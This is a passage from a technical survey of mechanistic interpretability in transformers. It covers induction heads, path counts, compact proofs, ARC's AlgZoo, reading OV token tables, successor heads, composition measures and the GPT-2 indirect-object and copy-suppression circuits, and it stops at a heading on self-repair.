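1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at the position of B attends to A. It writes W_OV^prev e_A to the residual stream there, so B's position now also carries information about the token before it.
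2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. Its score for B's position includes the term e_Aᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e_A, which is large because the product of the two middle matrices matches a token with itself.
3. The induction head attends to B's position, and its value circuit copies B to the logits.

A one-layer model can't do this because the key at B's position would contain only B and its position, so the head couldn't tell which token came before B. Experiments on simpler data support this. In *Attention with Markov*, transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads on sequences where each token depends only on the one before. Single-layer models had to learn the transition probabilities directly and often got stuck predicting each token at its overall frequency.

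Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics of language are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. If the account is right, the matching matrix in step 2 and the value circuit in step 3 should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong key composition, but strong composition need not be positive, so the test is not entirely circular.

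This is the minimal design. Heads in larger models can match more than one preceding token, and induction heads can form in a second way in models that keep position vectors in the residual stream.

The induction head's value circuit does the same thing as a one-layer copying head's. The induction head is more powerful because of how it chooses where to look, and that choice depends on the value circuit of a different head, the previous-token head. The previous-token head's OV circuit would be hard to interpret from its effect on the logits, because it mainly supplies keys.

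### Counting the paths

The expansion extends to any depth. With attention patterns held fixed, a path can bypass each layer or go through one of its H heads. That gives 1 + H choices per layer, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. The table's counts are calculated from the numbers of layers and heads, and cover attention layers only.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Paths | Pairs of heads in different layers |
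|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-head toy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-layer model | 2 | 12 | 169 | 144 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 9,504 |
| 80 layers of 64 heads | 80 | 64 | about 10¹⁴⁵ | 12.9 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | about 10²⁶⁶ | 129 million |

The two-layer model has 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads (virtual heads). In GPT-2 small, about 77% of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads.

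GPT-2 small adds up all 23 trillion paths in one pass through its 12 layers, so a high path count doesn't mean a model needs a lot of compute to run. The count matters only to someone who wants to read the terms one by one, as with the two-token model.

Pairs of heads are much more manageable, since a computer can calculate a composition score for each of 12.9 million pairs, but those scores don't determine the strength of longer paths. If one head writes strongly to a second, and the second to a third, both pairwise scores can be high. The three-head path still carries nothing if the third head reads only directions that the second did not get from the first.

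Attention scores have even more terms, because both the query and the key are sums over paths. For a second-layer head in the two-layer model, 13 query terms and 13 key terms give 169 products. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, there are 13²² products, or about 3 × 10²⁴.

### Which paths can be dropped

If long paths contribute little, an analyst can ignore most of the total. Elhage and colleagues devised a way of testing this without listing the paths:

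1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. The loss (prediction error) now reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it again, replacing each head's output with the one saved in step 2. Those outputs came from token embeddings alone, so the loss now reflects the direct path and all single-head paths. Save the new outputs.
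4. Repeat step 3 with the latest outputs. Each repetition lets in paths that go through one more head.

The change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of all paths of a given length. The number of runs grows with the number of layers, not the number of paths, so the method would also work on deep models.

In the two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads together had only a small effect. Most of the improvement beyond the direct path came from single second-layer heads. An analyst could therefore drop the virtual heads, which make up 144 of the 169 logit terms, while raising the average loss only slightly. Some of the dropped paths could still matter on rare texts, because those texts barely affect the average.

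Removing a head can also have a larger effect than dropping its paths to the logits. The paths from the previous-token head to the logits may contribute little, but deleting the head would stop the induction heads from attending to the right tokens. The test doesn't measure this effect because it fixes the attention patterns in advance.

There is little reason to expect the same result in larger models. Deeper models have far more virtual heads, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that these could suit small tasks that would waste a whole head, such as carrying the tense of a passage.

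### Where the expansion stops being exact

With the attention patterns and normalisation divisors held fixed, the path sum of an attention-only model is exact, but it describes the model only as it ran on one text. Deleting a term from the sum has a different effect from removing that path in the running model. Removing the path changes the residual vector, which changes the divisor at every later normalisation and rescales every other path through that normalisation. It can also change later attention patterns through query and key composition.

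The logits of a model with MLPs can't be fully expanded into a sum of linear paths from the tokens, because MLPs are nonlinear. In a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP, path expansion still works up to the input of each neuron. If w is the row of W_in that feeds a neuron, then w W_E gives the direct effect of each token on it, and w W_OV W_E gives the effect of a token that a head attends to. The computation is linear again after the nonlinear function, and in the last layer W_U W_out gives each neuron's effect on the logits. In a deep model, an analyst would have to restart the expansion at every MLP, starting from neurons instead of tokens. This requires knowing what the neurons represent, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding out.

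### The same task in one layer and in two

Small models trained on a single task avoid most of these complications. In indirect object identification, a much-studied task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of many heads across several layers.

Adhikari reduced the task to symbols. The input is a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a closing marker. The model must output the unrepeated name. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The models have eight dimensions, learned position vectors and no MLP or normalisation. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so perfect accuracy shows that a model can represent a solution, but not how it would handle new inputs.

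A single head attends about equally to the two names and gives each a probability of about 0.5, so it fails the task. Two heads in one layer solve it perfectly. Let c and w be the directions for the correct and wrong names. One head's output lies mostly along c + w. The other's lies mostly along c − w, but also has a component along c + w. When the two outputs are added, the wrong name roughly cancels.

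Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the repeat and to whichever of the first two names is unrepeated. The closing marker produces the same query on every input, and in a one-layer model the key at each position depends only on the name there. For a given pair of names in the first two places, the ratio between the head's attention to them is therefore the same whichever name comes third, so the head can't be finding the unrepeated name by comparing tokens. The averaged patterns can still differ, because different third names take different shares of the attention. The model doesn't need such a comparison to give the unrepeated name the highest logit. One head could copy the first two names equally while the other attends to the third and lowers that name's logit.

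Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. To see what the second head uses, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to that head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. By these figures queries and values matter most, but in the abstract Adhikari attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", including in the version published at an ACL workshop in July 2026. The drops don't measure only lost information. Accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction must also be pushing the model towards wrong answers.

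Value composition was therefore essential here, though it barely mattered in the two-layer language model. A rule such as "ignore virtual heads" needs to be tested again for each new model.

The same caution applies to comparing these circuits with GPT-2's. The symbolic models learn only this task, and names always appear in the same positions in their inputs. GPT-2 has to find names anywhere in a text, using heads that also serve other purposes. Adhikari suggests that such pressures may make circuits in large models more complicated than the task requires. The symbolic models also solve the task in different ways depending on their architecture, and a large model has room for all of these solutions and many others. A minimal circuit shows what is sufficient for a task. It can suggest hypotheses about a larger model, but it is not evidence about what that model does.

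### Trading proof length for certainty

The proofs that Gross and colleagues constructed for their largest-of-four models provide one way to judge an incomplete explanation of a small model. A proof must use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation omits, so each omission weakens the guarantee.

The exhaustive proof checks all 64⁴ inputs. The next proof relies on a head's output being a weighted average. If, for a given largest number and last number, the model answers correctly when each remaining number is the only other one present, it also answers correctly when they appear together, because a mixture of them can't be worse than the worst one alone. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases, and the exponent stays at 3 for longer lists, whereas each extra number multiplies the cases in the exhaustive proof by 64.

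Shorter proofs have to avoid checking even 64³ cases. They bound parts of the model separately, which lets a shared quantity take inconsistent values, as if the largest number were 5 in one part of the calculation and 60 in another. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by splitting a quantity into its average and a remainder, then moving the average into the other part of the calculation before taking the worst case. This works only if the remainder is small, which they knew from interpreting the model.

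| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Split into paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound parts separately, with the averaging step | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free numbers that a proof must still take from the model after using everything in the interpretation. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally left fewer of these numbers, so a short proof required more understanding. The averaging step doubled the guarantee while adding almost nothing to the proof's length. The interpretation's accuracy also mattered, since proofs that treat the attention-score table as having a single direction gave tighter bounds for models in which this was closer to the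 truth.

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case standard to estimates of typical behaviour.

### Tiny models that nobody has fully explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, takes that approach. It asks for a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of a model's accuracy deduced from the weights without trying sample inputs. Researchers can test such methods on ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC did not succeed in explaining it.

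The collection includes transformers, but ARC's worked examples are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a hidden vector:

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W^hh h_t + W^hi x_t)

ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The networks must give the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with 10 parameters is enough for a list of two numbers. Its inputs fall into a few regions, and in each region the gap between its two logits is its own linear function of the inputs. ARC checked every region and found two where the coefficients of the two inputs are equal in size to within about 1 part in 2,000. ARC used this to predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

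ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting surprise in bits. The count adds the surprise from every check that could have come out otherwise to whatever surprise remains about the model's accuracy. For a full explanation, the total should not exceed the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The 10-parameter case comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible. In a deep network the number of regions grows exponentially, so a list of them would contain far more bits than the weights. A list of 10¹⁴⁵ paths, even if someone could write it out, would also be longer than the model it was supposed to explain.

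The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and that four others compute closely related quantities, such as the largest number excluding one earlier entry. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built design. It also had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grew as the neurons became more complex. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

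Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The largest-of-four transformers have about 8,300 parameters, nearly 20 times as many, and their main tables are easy to read, but ARC's standard would be hard to meet for them too. By Gross and colleagues' operation counts, the 95.3% proof takes about as much computation as running the model on four random inputs. An accuracy estimate from four inputs would have a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points, while the proof's bound is guaranteed but is 4.6 points below the true figure.

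## Reading value circuits from the weights of trained language models

The token table W_U W_OV W_E carries over directly from attention-only models to large language models. Every head in a standard transformer has such a table, and a researcher can compute it from the weights without running the model on any text.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table has 128,000², or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, entries per head. It is easy to store because it is the product of two much smaller matrices, W_U W_O and W_V W_E. The first has one row per output token and the second has one column per source token, each with d_h numbers. At a head dimension d_h of 128, the two matrices together hold about 33 million numbers, 500 times fewer than the table. Reading every entry of the table at one per second would still take about 520 years. The harder problem is knowing which entries to look at, and whether they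 describe what the head does.

### What the table leaves out after the first layer

Using the table means assuming that a head reads token embeddings and affects the logits directly. Either assumption can fail in a deep model. By the middle layers, the residual vector for "bank" differs between sentences, but the table has only one column for that token.

On the output side, W_U shows only a head's direct effect on the logits. It misses anything the head writes along other directions for later heads and MLPs to read, such as the position information in the variant of the two-token example.

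Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, tried to measure how much of what attention heads write lies outside the input directions. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of 40-number vectors, where each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, but the inputs enter it along at most 40 independent directions. The first-layer heads seemed to copy the previous vector, yet their OV matrices did not look like copying matrices. As an explanation, Bhargav and Gu offered their finding that 84.15% of what these heads wrote lay outside the input directions.

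The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is a ratio of vector lengths, and a random vector in 128 dimensions would have about √(88/128), or 83%, of its length outside any given 40-dimensional subspace. The heads therefore wrote outside the input directions about as much as chance would predict. The measurement also has no direct equivalent in a language model. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its embeddings normally span the whole residual stream and no direction lies strictly outside them, although some directions affect the logits much less than others.

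The input side has a partial fix. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, passed every token through the model's first MLP before applying the value circuit:

W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

They call this the effective OV circuit. The MLP is nonlinear, but it works on one position at a time, so a researcher only has to run each vocabulary token through it once. The result is still a token table. It still omits what attention heads and later MLPs add to the input, and it leaves the output side unchanged.

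### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues used the effective circuit to find heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They collected tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, number words, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if the "Monday" column gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

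Such heads appeared in the GPT-2, Pythia (a set of open models built for research) and Llama 2 families, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This was some of the first evidence that a value circuit with a simple description recurs across model sizes. But the test is fairly lenient, since "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days, not the rest of the vocabulary.

To study what the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B reads, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's outputs. Some of its features represent a number's last digit, including one that is active on "2", "32", "second" and "February". Multiplying such a feature by W_U W_OV gives high scores to numbers whose last digit is one higher. In this case, the natural input to the value circuit is a feature that many tokens share, so a table with a separate column for each token hides the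 pattern.

The account is incomplete. The head favours numbers above the correct successor over numbers below it, and the last-digit features don't show this bias. Adding and subtracting the features also failed to steer the head's output for days and letters.

The same head also has other functions on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages and replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. Among the predictions that got worse, succession accounted for 38.2% of the increase in loss. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The acronym entries may well be in the same table, but someone checking only for successors would not find them.

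### Choosing which entries to read

The general method is older than the work on successor heads. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, gave a reason for applying the token table in every layer. Let R be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that R W_U = 1. Then for any residual vector x,

W_U W_OV x = (W_U W_OV R)(W_U x)

W_U x is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix in the first bracket therefore turns one list of token scores into another, whatever layer x comes from.

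This identity is exact, but Dar and colleagues used the transpose of W_U as R instead of an exact inverse. People can read only the top few of 50,000 tokens, and with the usual inverse those few represent the vector poorly. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the transpose gives the ordinary table W_U W_OV W_E. This table is easier to read, but it is an approximation for later layers.

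Dar and colleagues computed the table for the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, chose a few by hand and listed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for each. The lists showed themes such as word parts, gender, geography and spelling. Because they chose the heads by hand, we can't tell how many of the 384 would show themes as clearly.

Other tests in the same work were less selective. Dar and colleagues trained the top layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Changes in W_V often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes in W_O did not. They also compared two BERT models trained from different random seeds. After projection, each layer tended to match the same-numbered layer in the other model, while the matches looked random without projection. The vocabulary therefore gives separately trained models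 a roughly common frame of reference.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, identified two problems with listing the highest-scoring pairs. Tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores for that reason alone, and a single source token can fill the whole list. They instead measured how much W_OV stretches each token's vector,

‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

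and selected the 30 tokens with the largest ratios. For each of these, they listed the five outputs with the highest scores. In GPT-2 xl, the lists from the two methods shared on average about 1% of their entries. What a reader concludes about a head could therefore depend heavily on how the entries were ranked.

Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o their lists for all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and it described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. People checked a sample and found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

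The rate is low in early layers even though first-layer heads are the ones that read embeddings directly. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features that later layers use and that don't correspond to output tokens. If so, the output side of the table is the larger problem in early layers.

### Testing for twenty relations

Elhelo and Geva also searched the tables for 20 specific relations, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. For each relation, they prepared token pairs and measured the share in which the second token's score was among the top scores in the first token's column, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed this test, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with random heads.

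They did this for six models, from GPT-2 xl and Microsoft's Phi-2 up to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. To check the results against behaviour, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head's score from the weights correlated with its score on the prompts at 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but at only about 0.45 for the location of a work or the products of a company.

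Context weakened some of these results. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself to 0.36 with normal attention. The relations also held for names that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was similar to or higher than for single-token names.

A second check removed the heads that scored highest for a relation (up to 150 in Pythia 12B) and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the model's accuracy on prompts that require the relation.

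| Relation | All heads present | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Object to broader category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

These are large effects for a ranking that uses only the weights. They show that the highest-scoring heads matter as a group, but because so many heads were removed together, they don't confirm the description of any single head. Some of the heads also contribute to other tasks, since removing the ones for comparatives reduced accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The effects were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, although removing the relation heads still had a larger effect than the random and control baselines for 9 of 11 relations.

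The tables also contained more candidates than earlier studies of behaviour had found. In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva recovered the known name-copying heads and found 25 other heads that implement similar operations. They suggest that these heads may be active in tasks nobody has studied. Alternatively, the weights may allow operations that the heads' attention patterns rarely trigger. Examining the value circuit alone can't show which explanation is right.

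Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that the tokens most closely aligned with the outputs of one GPT-2 small head are largely political. To connect each head's tokens to its behaviour, they then ran the model on web text to see which tokens the head promotes, but got no meaningful result. They suggest this was because most of the text was unrelated to the heads' tokens.

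### Singular vectors as parts of a head

A table describes the head as one unit, although the head may do several things. Dar and colleagues also divided heads into smaller parts by pairing each row of W_V with the matching column of W_O, but these parts depend on the choice of basis inside the head, which is arbitrary.

The singular value decomposition avoids this problem. It writes the OV circuit as

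W_OV = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

with at most d_h terms. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. Each term measures how much of v_k is present at the attended position, multiplies that number by s_k and writes the result along u_k. A researcher can then compute W_U u_k to see which tokens the term promotes.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black described this approach in a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. According to Elhelo and Geva, Millidge and Black used a language model to interpret the token lists but did not connect a head's inputs to its outputs. A list of capital cities, for example, would not show whether the head reads countries, other capitals or something else.

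*Beyond Components* (2025), by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, continued the work on singular vectors in transformer circuits. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite it as finding that many heads have several functions, which is the main reason to look for parts smaller than a head.

Singular vectors are not guaranteed to match those functions. The decomposition requires directions at right angles, whereas features in superposition overlap. If two singular values are equal, the two corresponding pairs of singular vectors can be rotated together to give an equally valid decomposition. So even when a token list looks coherent, researchers still need to test what the singular vector does in the model.

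### Matching one head's output to another's input

Some heads produce outputs that are mainly used by later heads. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues measures these connections, which a list of promoted tokens does not describe. In their two-layer model, the score identified the link between previous-token and induction heads.

It did much worse in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested pairs of heads known to interact in the indirect-object task and found that they did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

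The algebra suggests why. Let c_k be the score for a single term s_k u_k v_kᵀ of the earlier head. The square of the full score is then a weighted average:

(full score)² = (Σ s_k² c_k²) / (Σ s_k²)

In GPT-2 small, the typical score for a random direction is about 1/√768, or 0.036. If a head has 64 equally strong terms, and one scores 0.2 while the rest are at the random level, the full score rises only to 0.044, so a strong connection through one direction is hard to see in the average.

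Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the terms separately. In the indirect-object circuit, mover heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads stop them from attending to the repeated name. One term of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant term too. Value composition gave a similar result, in which two terms of a head that detects repeated tokens connected it to the inhibition heads.

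They tested the connections by editing the weights. For three of the four inhibition heads, setting the singular value of the best-matching term to zero reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, while the same edit to the fourth had little effect. These are moderate changes, but each edit removed only one of a head's 64 terms.

When Merullo and colleagues set an inhibition head's output to different points along the channel, the mover head switched between avoiding the first name and avoiding the second, whatever the names were. The channel carries the names' relative position rather than their identities, so a table of token pairs would be a poor way to read it.

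Swapping the channel's content between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the average logit gap between the two names, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. The figure was 45.1% for a direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose.

The same channels affected performance on a harder task, in which the model must name the item missing from a repeated list. Merullo and colleagues moved the outputs of three inhibition terms to a region chosen by the position of the correct answer. With three items, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channel can direct the model's choice, but it isn't a practical way to improve the model because it requires knowing the correct answer's position.

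This method needed a circuit that others had already mapped, at least to find the first pairs. It also found no equivalent channel for the key composition behind induction heads. One likely reason is that matching a previous token requires enough dimensions to distinguish thousands of tokens, so no single term dominates.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compared whole subspaces, such as the one an earlier head's W_O can write to and the one a later head's W_V can read from. The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap.

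The calculation finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. If the angles between the pairs are θ_1, θ_2, …, the kernel is

cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_(d_h)

The score is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and d_h if they coincide. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3 (64²/768) out of a maximum of 64.

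The kernel does not account for how strongly a head reads or writes each direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a few directions with large singular values can dominate the composition score. It can also be a drawback, because an overlap in directions that a head barely uses counts as much as an overlap in its main ones.

The kernel also works with rotary encoding, because the rotation acts after W_Q and W_K have read the residual stream and so doesn't change the subspace that each matrix reads. The rotation does come between W_Q and W_K, which is why Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key composition scores for rotary models.

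To compare their results with known circuits, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small and checked whether the heads in the top pairs were among 36 with a labelled role related to the indirect-object task. They did the same for two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. An uninformative ranking would score roughly 0.25 for GPT-2 small, because a quarter of its heads are labelled.

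| Model | Earlier output compared with later | Projection kernel | Composition score | Best of three other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Query | 0.446 | 0.227 | 0.337 |
| GPT-2 small | Key | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 |
| GPT-2 small | Value | 0.289 | 0.215 | 0.428 |
| BLOOM-560M | Query | 0.358 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| BLOOM-560M | Key | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
| BLOOM-560M | Value | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.193 |
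| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Query | 0.247 | 0.140 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Key | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Value | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.135 |

The kernel has the best average score in each model, but it is never the best measure for value composition. In GPT-2 small, its value score is barely above the uninformative level. The method therefore works mostly for finding how one head influences where another attends, and much less well for tracing value composition.

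The test is also indirect, because a measure scores well for finding labelled heads even if the two heads in a pair have no known connection. Some known connections were missing from the top 30 pairs of each type, including those from repeated-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head. And the labels cover only one task, so a pair that counts as an error here could be important in another task.

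The kernel did lead to one new observation, that head 4.7 of GPT-2 small reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this that the head relays information at each position. They then ran the model and found that the head mostly attends from each position to itself. The residual stream already carries information forward without any head, and they have not established what this head adds.

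### Newer attention designs and the value circuit

Most of these methods assume that each head has its own value matrix. In grouped-query attention, two heads in a group share W_V, the reading side of their OV circuits, so their token tables have a common factor:

(W_U W_O¹)(W_V W_E) and (W_U W_O²)(W_V W_E)

If W_V maps two tokens to the same value vector, each head in the group also maps them to the same output, though that output can differ between heads.

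Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in the Llama 3.1 models often also implement the same relations or suppress the same outputs. Grouping saves an analyst some work in studying what heads read, but it makes comparisons between heads less informative. The projection kernel gives every head in a group the same score when it compares an earlier output with their shared keys or values. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out of their search for relay heads because of these ties.

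Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shares the reading side in another way. The model first compresses the residual vector at each position into a shorter vector, W_down x_j, which all heads in the layer use. Each head then expands it with its own matrix, so its OV circuit is

W_O W_up W_down

Together, the heads in a layer can read no more dimensions than the compressed vector has. Within that limit, each head can read different directions, so the heads have less in common than heads in a group that shares one value matrix.

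Some recent models are hybrids that replace softmax attention with linear attention in many layers. A basic linear-attention head keeps a running matrix Z_i = Z_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ and reads it with the current query. Its output is

W_O Z_i q_i = Σ_j (k_j · q_i) W_O W_V x_j

The value circuit is the same product as before, but the weights in front of it can now be negative and need not add up to 1. Versions that gradually erase old keys from Z also keep this form, although the weight on a token then depends on the tokens after it. If a design passes the values through a nonlinear function before storing them, no single matrix describes what the head moves.

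A design that mixes attention patterns between heads changes the value circuit more. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, give the example of a head that can turn "apple" into "fruit" but has trouble finding the right word to attend to. With mixing, it can borrow attention weights from other heads. If head h uses a mixture of the patterns A_j with weights C_hj, everything that the layer moves with pattern A_j goes through the combined circuit

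Σ_h C_hj W_O^h W_V^h

When the mixing weights are fixed, an analyst can compute this sum and read it like any other OV circuit, although its rank can be as high as the number of heads times d_h. Xiao and colleagues built models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in which the mixing weights depend on the current query and key. They show that this version has no equivalent set of fixed value and output matrices. The weights still determine W_O^h W_V^h for each head, but the attention patterns this product is combined with vary between pairs of tokens.

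## Removing and swapping heads in large models

A token table does not show whether the model uses a head for a particular task. To find out, researchers run the model on prompts for the task and apply ablation or activation patching to the head. These methods work in the last layer as well as in the first because they don't require knowing what the head's input means.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

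The standard example is the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper scores the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one part of the model receives from another:

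1. Run the model on a normal prompt. Run it again on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
2. Pick a head and a destination, such as the logits. Give the destination the head's output from the second run, while the other heads keep their outputs from the first.
3. Recompute everything after the destination and note how far the logit difference falls.
4. Make the most important heads the new destinations, treating their queries, keys and values separately, and repeat.

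The circuit has three mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. Their value circuits copy names in general. In more than 95% of samples, the name a head would attend to was among the five tokens that head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The four inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, work by changing the name movers' queries. They depend on value composition with heads that detect the repetition, some of which are induction heads. In this task, the induction heads mainly supply the position of the repeated name's first mention. Altering the position information in the detecting heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the inhibition heads, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8%. So a head's best-known behaviour can be a poor guide to what it contributes to a given task.

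The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues put its size at 1.1% of the model, but they count each head separately at each token position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three random names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This is a fairly weak test, because a smaller circuit without two of the seven classes of heads came closer to the full model. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should then do equally badly. But when they searched for sets of heads that would break this match, they found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the 26 heads are not a complete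 account even of this one task.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail the task. Still, the account predicted a weakness. If the model identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, then repeating the correct name too should confuse it. On such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

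### One head explained across ordinary text

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained this by studying head 10.7 on general web text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This copy suppression usually improves the model's predictions, although it works against the right answer in the indirect-object task.

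The value circuit fits this description well. McDougall and colleagues computed the head's token table with the first MLP included, as in the work on successor heads. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, this held in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. For this head, then, analysing the weights gave a nearly correct account of its behaviour.

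They also measured how much of the head's effect the description covers. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced everything else with averages. They then compared how far the model's predictions moved with how far they moved when the head's whole direct effect was gone:

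effect explained = 1 − (shift with copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the value side gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention side gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part comes from what the head writes. But the test uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't require a prediction of how strongly the head will attend. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain that strength precisely.

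### Self-repair

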